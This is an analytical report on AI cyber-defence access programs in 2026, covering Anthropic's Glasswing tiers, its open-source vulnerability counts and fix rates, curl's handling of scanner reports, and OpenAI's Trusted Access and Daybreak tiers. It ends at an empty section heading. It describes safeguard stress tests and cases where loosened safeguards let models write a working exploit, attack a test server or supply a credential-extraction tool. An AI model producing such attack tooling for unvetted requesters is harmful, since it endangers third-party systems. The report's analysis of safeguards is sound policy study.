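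| What applicants must show | Identity or business registration, and a description of their work | Also a record in the field, such as certifications, an accreditation or credit for a recent CVE | Also their authority to test such systems, and which tasks Red Team Access would not let them do |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

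Members also have to protect their own accounts. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and access keys that expire within a week. The higher tiers also require devices that the organization controls and background checks on staff. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules and switches access off if, for instance, a key lasts too long. Beals's complaint applies best to the other rules, such as the background checks, where Anthropic trusts the organization to say truthfully whether it complies.

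Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). They kept broader permissions than a newcomer with the same job would get, which is a little odd because most of them joined to search their own code. Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for Specialized Access, and that Defense Access suits most operators.

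#### The US government's part

The government's role grew over the six months. In April, Anthropic mentioned only discussions with officials about what the model could do. It consulted the government before the June expansion, and by August it was choosing new Glasswing members with its "partners in the U.S. Government". Anthropic calls the reviews for Specialized Access a collaboration, which leaves open whether officials can veto an applicant.

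The arrangement may be awkward for members outside the United States. A foreign company that wants to test its own country's power grid with fewer restrictions now has to go through a review involving the American government. In 2026 the American government also issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the more restricted version that Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic was offering successors to both by October, but defenders who build their security around a restricted model have to allow for such interruptions.

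#### A test of the safeguards

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each challenge under each tier's safeguards. For a user outside the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

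ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, so its 68% under Red Team Access is effectively its full strength. Anthropic took the results as evidence that it could share these capabilities safely. They show that the lowest tier removes most of what an attacker would want. But under Red Team Access, automatic blocks offered no protection against the kind of attack tested. Safety in that tier depends on vetting applicants well and spotting misuse in the data that Anthropic keeps.

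The test also used Opus 5.5, while members of every tier can use Mythos 5.1, so its results may understate what a dishonest member could do.

### The partners' first month

Anthropic published the first results in a post on May 22, about six weeks after the launch. It reported that after one month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, for a combined total of more than 10,000. The post's opening attributes that total to Anthropic and its partners jointly, but a later passage and the June announcement attribute it to the partners alone.

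Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, gave the most detailed example. It found 2,000 bugs in the systems its service depends on, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Its engineers considered the model's false alarm rate lower than that of human testers, though Anthropic doesn't report either rate.

Other companies reported more patches. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products, put out a release with over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time. At one partner bank, the model helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests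 that defenders can use such a model for more than searching code.

These results are easily confused with those of Anthropic's separate scans of open-source projects. SiliconANGLE credited Glasswing participants with more than 23,000 vulnerabilities, a figure Anthropic had given for its own open-source scans. Most of those were still the model's unchecked estimates. Anthropic did not explain how far the partners had checked their 10,000 findings, or whether the severity ratings came from the partners' engineers or from the model. Engineers' ratings could differ considerably from the model's. When outside experts reviewed flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source code, they confirmed that rating for only 62%.

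### What the October survey counted

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, or about one in four, were rated high or critical severity, which is close to Cloudflare's one in five.

The figures come from a survey by Anthropic. CNA, Help Net Security and ETV Bharat all repeat the word "verified" without defining it. It presumably means that each partner's own staff had confirmed that the flaw was real. However, ETV Bharat reports that the organizations sorted their findings in different ways, so the standard probably varied. One company might count only flaws that an attacker could reach, while another might count every unsafe line that an engineer agreed to change.

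The survey is also small. ETV Bharat reports that it covers 33 reports, while Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives the figure as 33 organizations. The average is 3,900 vulnerabilities each, though a few very large companies may account for most of them.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. It may have simply scaled up the reported total, since only 33 of Glasswing's roughly 200 members, about a sixth, reported results. That assumes the other members found about as much as those who reported. But partners with impressive results had more reason to answer, and those who joined in June had less than two months before the survey period ended. The 129,000 figure is therefore a better guide to what the program achieved than any multiple of it.

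Even less information is available about repairs. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches so far, which is 7% of all the findings. Fewer than half of the partners gave a number for patches, often because the work was still under way, so the total leaves out any repairs by the rest. The true share of findings fixed could be several times higher or still be low, and there isn't enough survey data to tell which.

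### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

Mozilla used two of Anthropic's models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It first found flaws in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model when Glasswing launched. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic describes this as over ten times more than with Opus 4.6, so the earlier total was at most 27.

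The second result is more striking because Opus 4.6 had already searched the code and had the chance to find the easier flaws before Mythos Preview searched it.

The increase still doesn't measure how much better the newer model is. Anthropic doesn't report how long each search took, how much of the browser it covered or how many people worked on it. If Mozilla searched five times as much code the second time, an equally good model might have found around 135 flaws, half of the total. Mozilla's engineers had also had practice by then at using a model for this work. Anthropic doesn't break down the 271 flaws by severity either, so the number can't be compared with Cloudflare's 400 serious flaws.

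For defense, it matters more that Mozilla fixed all 271 vulnerabilities. Most of Glasswing's published figures count discoveries rather than fixes. Mozilla's figure is also easier to check than the others, because Firefox's code is public and outsiders can read each change. Quartz (2026) reported in May that both Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks had publicly credited Mythos with finding vulnerabilities in their products.

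### Why Mozilla could finish the job

Mozilla controls nearly every step between finding a flaw and protecting a user. Its engineers know the code, so they can judge quickly whether a report is right and whether a patch will break something. They don't have to write a report for someone outside Mozilla and wait for an answer. Mozilla also sets its own release schedule, with a new version about every four weeks. Most copies of Firefox download it automatically and install it when the user restarts the browser.

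The developers of Ghost wrote their patch just as quickly, but thousands of website owners then had to install it. Automatic updates also leave attackers much less time to use what they learn from a patch. Some people still stay exposed, including those who turn updates off or leave the browser running for weeks.

Anthropic saw the same advantage among ordinary business customers. Within three weeks of Claude Security's release, companies had used it with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. These patches came faster than fixes for the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

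Cloudflare has even more control than Mozilla over its main service because it runs the software on its own computers. When it repairs a flaw there, its customers are protected without installing anything.

Other Glasswing partners have less control. Palo Alto Networks can write a patch for a firewall, but the hospital or power company that bought the firewall often has to test and install it. A release with five times the usual number of patches can protect that customer better, but it also adds to the backlog if its staff could barely keep up before. The Linux Foundation supports many projects whose maintainers it doesn't direct, so it can't order them to make a repair.

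The Firefox result is thus about the best that early access can do, and expecting it from every member would be a mistake. Anthropic seems to agree. When it introduced a larger effort called the Cyber Mission on October 8, it acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough (Anthropic, 2026). The new effort starts with critical infrastructure, where Anthropic will send engineers to work on site, and with open-source software.

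### How far outsiders can trust the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic or from partners whose results Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic sells the model, and reports of thousands of hidden flaws help advertise it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the program a fantastic PR move. He objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch, found something "fishy" about the data, and said asking the public to trust Anthropic without details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

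Part of this is fair. His point about patches fits the May figures for open-source software well, but Anthropic had not then published a total for repairs in the partners' own code, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was true there. Anthropic can cite outside testing of the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks on computer networks. That is good evidence that the model is capable, but it doesn't verify the partners' counts or show that rival models would have found fewer flaws in the same code.

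The partners' incentives are mixed. They received free credits and early access, and might not want to disappoint the company that provided them. However, software makers don't like announcing that their products contain hundreds of serious flaws, and Cloudflare and Mozilla have technical customers who would notice unfounded claims. The partners seem unlikely to have invented findings, but they may have counted generously, especially since the survey had no common definitions.

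Anthropic says it is withholding details because publishing them too early would help attackers. In May, most of the partners' findings were only weeks old, well within the 90 days usually allowed before disclosure. The company promised to publish much more detail once the patches were widely installed.

For some of the unpatched flaws it found itself, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of each description, a short code that anyone can compute from the text but that can't be turned back into it. When Anthropic releases a description, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. This prevents Anthropic from claiming credit for a flaw that someone else found later. The hashes can't show that a flaw was serious, and they don't cover what the partners found.

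People also disagreed over what partners could tell each other and the public. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks, Quartz reported. Secrecy that protects users from attackers can also keep another company from learning that it has the same flaw.

Anthropic's reason for withholding information is good when applied to the location of an unfixed flaw, but much weaker when applied to totals. Attackers would gain little from knowing how many flaws the partners had collectively confirmed and fixed, or how many of those fixes had reached users. A single company might not want to admit how many unfixed flaws it has, but Anthropic already combines the partners' numbers when it counts discoveries, and it could do the same for fixes. The timing argument has also weakened, because by October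 the flaws from the first month were well over 90 days old.

Shorter disclosure deadlines won't fill the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that the limits taking effect in January 2027 cover flaws that Anthropic reports to others. When a partner finds a flaw in its own code, no outsider is waiting to publish it, and the partner can repair it or leave it without telling anyone.

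## Anthropic's open-source scans: many findings, few recorded fixes

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to check than the partners' results. The code belongs to other people, so Anthropic has to tell them what it found, and anyone can see whether they changed it. Since May 2026 the company has kept a running count on a public dashboard, which listed almost 38,000 suspected flaws and 629 known fixes on November 2.

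### The May figures, stage by stage

By May 22 Anthropic had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated the severity of each suspected flaw, and people then checked some of those it had rated high or critical ("serious"). Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking.

| Stage | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
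| Serious, by the model's estimate | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of the estimated serious flaws |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Real and serious | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |

About one in ten of the flaws checked was not real, and more than a quarter were real but less severe than the model had estimated. Some of the rest were very severe. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, the model found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used this to set up a fake bank site that browsers and other programs would accept as genuine.

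From these numbers Anthropic projected that the scans had already turned up nearly 3,900 serious flaws (62.4% of 6,202, or about 3,870). This assumes that the 4,450 flaws nobody had checked would be confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 that people had checked. If the checked flaws were a random sample, that would be a safe assumption, and the error would be under 150 flaws either way. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose which serious flaws to check first. If the firms began with the clearest or most alarming ones, the rest would probably be confirmed less often. At half the rate, the total would be about 2,500.

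The projection also leaves out the 16,800 or so candidates that the model considered less severe, and some of those may be serious too. There is very little evidence either way. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities, so only about 150 of their reviews can have covered this much larger group. (The article gives 281 as the number of projects scanned. That is the number of projects that had received reports.)

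The counts fall much faster after the checking stage. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

### Why so few flaws had patches

Searching another thousand projects mostly takes computing time, but every later step takes human work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, check whether a fix already exists, and write the report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, and design a change that doesn't break anything else.

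Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, so it probably leaves out the hardest ones. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Open-source maintainers were already busy. In April the programmer Simon Willison collected statements from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl. Both said the AI-written reports they received had recently gone from worthless to good. Stenberg was spending hours a day on them. Good reports can take more time than bad ones, because a maintainer can dismiss an obviously wrong report in a minute but has to act on a correct one.

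Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day deadline. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for fixes and probably misses some. The company also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

The first reason no longer applies. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by May 22, and the normal 90-day deadline had passed for all of them by August 20. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who follows Anthropic's findings, reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September. Even if all 421 were for flaws reported by May 22, only about a quarter of those reports had led to a known patch by the deadline. Fixes missing from the dashboard and duplicate reports would raise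 that share, but they would have to be very common to raise it much.

### The dashboard in November

The numbers for all severities grew a great deal between May and November, as the counts published by Anthropic show:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
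| Reported without outside review (part of the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Over the same months, the share that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, and the number of unanswered reports rose from 145 to 1,452. Part of the fall may only reflect recent reports that maintainers hadn't got to yet, but the acknowledged share would also fall if maintainers were falling behind.

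Anthropic calls human review the step that limits its pace, but reporting has also lagged. Of the 6,009 flaws the firms confirmed, the dashboard lists only 1,862 as reported after review. Some of the remaining roughly 4,100 will be duplicates or flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers by the direct route, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

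The company also keeps a ledger, which lists a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A reader can't learn the name of the project from an entry until the disclosure period ends. The ledger's 7,349 entries divide as follows:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Reported, with no fix marked | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
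| Withdrawn | 419 |

### VulnCheck's criticism and a reply

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities but complains that Anthropic's results don't match what it promised in April. Of 37,966 findings, the ledger listed 217 as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes were new since September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings in the same period. There were nearly eight times as many duplicates as fixes. Yet the true-positive rate had gone up, which made Garrity doubt that it accounted for duplicates and withdrawals at all.

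He also counted 442 CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. This is his weakest argument, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no public record yet, and the CVE catalog gives a flaw in an obscure plugin the same weight as one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The public part of Anthropic's list includes flaws in OpenSSL, the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel.

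Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's post with the dashboard and found that the numbers were right but that Garrity had interpreted some of them too harshly. The ledger leaves out everything that Glasswing partners found in their own code, where they reported 129,000 flaws, so it can't be used to judge Glasswing as a whole. The dashboard counts 629 fixes, almost three times the number Garrity used. The true-positive rate applies only to the 17% of findings that outside firms have reviewed.

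Cornelißen agreed with Garrity that the burden falls on maintainers. He also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. He has an interest too, since he runs a small service that uses AI to look for flaws in open-source projects. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, checking each one first, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is far higher than Anthropic's 12%, though a person can give each report more attention when there are 120 of them than when there are 5,000.

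### 217 fixes or 629

The dashboard is the better source for fixes because it counts every reported flaw that Anthropic knows has a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. Anthropic doesn't explain why the ledger lists fewer fixes. The 412 missing fixes are probably among the flaws that the ledger still lists only as reported, because its 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 reported ones add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087 reports.

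One possible reason is that Anthropic marks an entry as fixed only when it reveals its details. In September, Garrity could match all 202 fixed entries to named projects, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In September, Garrity compared the dashboard's 421 fixes with the ledger's 202 and asked whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly. In November he used only the ledger and reported 217 fixes, an increase of 15. The dashboard's count grew by 208 between his two posts. His count of 442 CVEs also suggests that 217 is too low, because a CVE is usually published together with a patch, though some of the 442 may come from other work by Anthropic's researchers.

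The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced before anyone checked it. Most of the 37,966 have never reached a maintainer, who can hardly be expected to fix them. Dividing by that number gives a measure of how much of the model's output has led to a repair so far:

| Fixes as a share of | 217 fixes (ledger) | 629 fixes (dashboard) |
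| --- | --- | --- |
| 37,966 candidates | 0.57% | 1.7% |
| 5,087 reported flaws | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The bottom right figure is the best guide to how maintainers have responded, and it is still low. It may be an undercount because of the unannounced patches Anthropic mentioned in May, but the company has no estimate of how many it misses. The dashboard also doesn't cover whether users have installed the patches.

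*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) made the numbers harder to follow. Poireault wrote that 5,276 of the ledger's entries had been validated as real and unique. That number is what remains of 7,349 after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals, and it includes flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers without any outside check. He also wrote that the 217 fixes were less than 0.5% of all findings, but they are 0.57%. He described the 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are 92% of the 5,276 and almost 13% of all 37,966 candidates.

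### What the duplicates are

Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. He read the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, as proof. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

In the ledger, Anthropic labels findings as duplicates when two of its own turn out to be the same bug. It withdraws a finding that repeats an already known issue, and it also withdraws an entry when an edit to the details produces a new hash. The 419 withdrawals therefore aren't all mistakes by the model.

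In November, Anthropic lowered its totals for reports sent and acknowledged, explaining that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of each other. In October it had reported sending maintainers about 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November dashboard shows 3,225. The difference is close to the number of new duplicates. Maintainers therefore seem to have received roughly 1,700 reports of bugs that Anthropic had already sent them, and to have had to spot the duplicates themselves, a job that human review was supposed to do.

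Garrity is right that the true-positive rate makes the reports sound more useful than they are. Anthropic counts a flaw as a true positive when the reviewing firm confirms that it is real, even if it was already known or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. A maintainer who hears that 94% of findings are true positives might reasonably expect 94 out of 100 to be worth fixing. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

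The model also tends to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers usually record a rating only when they publish a security advisory, so this comparison mostly leaves out flaws they thought too minor for one. Including those flaws would probably widen the gap.

### 45 reports to curl

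Stenberg, who has dealt with two batches of these reports, gives the most detailed account of receiving them. In May, Anthropic's model flagged five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities in curl. After hours of work, his team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

The second batch came from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic had launched in October. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), curl signed up at the end of October and received an automated email on November 5 reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated one medium and 44 low. The email also included 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analyzed when Stenberg wrote.

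VulnCheck and Poireault reported an interim count, from when curl had made 34 of the reports public. At that point the team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. Poireault added that Stenberg had analyzed the reports with OSS Scanner, but the scanner wrote them and curl's maintainers judged them. Their verdict on all 45 was:

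| Verdict | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but far too quick to call a bug a vulnerability. He adds that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so a few of the 36 real problems that didn't qualify might have done so a year earlier. Overrated severity can't be the main reason so few qualified, because the scanner had rated nearly all of the findings low.

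Handling the batch took days. Stenberg had to file each report separately in curl's public tracker, and he spaced them out to spare his colleagues. The reports were much too long. Some suggested patches were almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the text and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he published his account. Many were problems no user had ever run into, and he said curl might leave the program if the findings stayed this trivial.

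Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, also used the same scanner to find what Stenberg calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. When a user uploaded a file, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released, and in the right conditions could run its own code on the user's computer. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult and that most attempts would just crash the program. Still, this flaw probably matters more than the other 45 reports combined. Tong reported it with a working demonstration that Stenberg called "awesome", while the batch of 45 came straight from the model.

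Anthropic's reports are only some of those curl has to handle. Stenberg writes that the project has received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI, and that hallucinated reports have almost disappeared since spring. He can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if curl refuses to register a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue the CVE.

Because its maintainers were short of time, curl stopped handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in private on October 26. People now report them in the public tracker, where volunteers can help assess and fix them, and only high and critical ones stay secret. Defenders lose the head start that private reporting gave them on the minor flaws, and Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

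### OSS Scanner

Anthropic opened OSS Scanner on October 8 because people could not keep up with what its models were finding. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that the company had by then found more than 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000. Several maintainers had asked to see every finding without waiting for a review, and the roughly 5,000 unreviewed reports went to projects that had asked for them. But the dashboard lists requests as only one reason for sending reports directly, so some maintainers may have received unreviewed findings they didn't ask for.

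The service, modeled on Google's OSS-Fuzz, makes this direct route permanent. Projects apply by submitting a configuration file and a test environment without internet access. Anthropic considers each application individually and looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. It had received 116 applications by the launch.

Accepted projects get an initial scan, then repeat scans for new flaws and ones missed earlier. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed fix if the model has one. No one at Anthropic reviews the report before the project receives it. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company's warning that reports may be "incorrect or invalid".

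Anthropic had tested an early version of the scans. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), security testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the reports his project received, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

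That is a much better result than curl's, but the two results are compatible. The test covered only serious findings, while curl's batch had none. The hired testers judged whether a flaw was real and fit to report, while curl's maintainers judged whether it could hurt curl's users. Curl has also been examined unusually closely, so a serious flaw that is easy to find is unlikely to have survived. A less examined project might get more from its first scan.

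The service spares maintainers some of the burdens of unsolicited reports. Unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. A project can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as untrusted, how to rate severity and what kind of patches it wants, and it can pause the reports or go back to receiving only reviewed ones. Stenberg doubts that staying out would have saved curl much work, because other people with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

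But the checking shifts to the maintainers, as Garrity says. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to send reports that a person has reviewed, at a pace the project can manage. The scanner sent curl 45 reports at once, and curl's volunteers did the sorting that a paid firm would otherwise have done, going through nine reports for every vulnerability they confirmed.

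Anthropic recommends the service to teams that already keep up with their verified serious reports and have time to look into more. OpenSSL, which has paid engineers, may well qualify. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down do not. The reviewed route, which has a backlog of confirmed flaws not yet reported, is still better for them.

More money for repairs could help those projects. The credits Anthropic committed in August are for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Infobae reports that the company's Defender Advantage Fund keeps OSS Scanner free for maintainers, so at least some of that fund pays for finding more flaws. Credits can also pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to read each draft, and curl's maintainers usually wrote the fix themselves.

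## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: wider access by verified identity

Anthropic's open-source scans give maintainers findings but not the model that produced them. OpenAI has put more effort into letting defenders use its models themselves. Since February 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber program has asked people to verify their identity, and its models refuse fewer security requests from those who do. At first, most members used the same model as the general public, but with fewer refusals.

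### From the February pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI started the program as a pilot on February 5, together with a new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's risk scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack, but it tightened its safeguards as a precaution and warned that the safeguards might hinder legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the code or to attack someone who runs it. OpenAI also expected many capable models, some of them open-weight, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its models first.

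On April 14, a week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled software without its source code. Investigators of malicious software often have only the compiled version. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that Trusted Access for Cyber was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only vetted security companies, organizations and researchers would get the new model at first.

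GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7. The same month, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a broader security program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* explains that Trusted Access became the part of Daybreak that governs who may use which capabilities. In June, OpenAI added a scheme for security companies and Patch the Planet, a scheme for repairing open-source software.

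In early August OpenAI delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because safety tests had shown that it had critical hacking abilities. Days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, who had been complaining that all the leading models often refused their requests. It also divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work.

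OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. On November 5 it opened GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, and access was still limited to them in mid-November. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on CyberScoop and TechCrunch.

### The three levels of May

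Individuals can verify their identity on OpenAI's website, while companies apply through their OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Willison (2026) reports that individuals submit a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a note on OpenAI's post of the same name.

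A request can fail at two points. Classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of misuse, may block it. If they don't, the model may still refuse, because OpenAI has trained it to turn down certain kinds of work. Approval under Trusted Access makes the classifiers block less, but a defender needs a different model, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, to get past the model's refusals.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels, which correspond roughly to the levels of November:

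| | GPT-5.5 by default | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could use it | Anyone | Verified defenders | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview |
| Intended work | General and programming tasks | Reviewing code, ranking vulnerabilities, analyzing malicious software, checking patches | Also authorized attacks, and controlled tests of whether a flaw is exploitable |
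| Nearest level in November | Public models | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |

OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders. At that level, its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

### The same request from two accounts

OpenAI published an example of how approval changes the model's response. A user asked for a working exploit, with documentation, for a flaw that the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, had announced in December 2025. Under the default safeguards, OpenAI's system either flagged the chat or let the model refuse and suggest safer alternatives, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to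 test it on, and the documentation.

The user then asked the models to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, it carried out the attack on a test server and took control of the server.

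In the first case, the request was worded identically and only the account differed. A defender might want the exploit to test a patch, while a criminal might want it to attack unpatched sites. OpenAI can't tell the two apart by reading the request, so it relies on what it knows about the person. The second case is more concerning because nothing in the published request shows that the user had permission to attack the site.

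In August OpenAI measured the difference between the levels. It gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often they complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
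| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test. OpenAI had removed its screening for Blue users, but the model still declined nearly every request. The test doesn't cover the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, so the 2% understates Blue's value to most security teams. It may be about right for a researcher who has to prove that a serious flaw is exploitable. OpenAI designed the test, and the score measures how often a model answered, not whether its answers worked.

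The August examples also show that OpenAI had loosened its limits since May, when it listed credential theft among the activities it still blocked for approved defenders. When asked for a tool to extract protected login data from a browser, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied one, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Professional testers sometimes need such tools, but a thief would make the same request.

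### After approval

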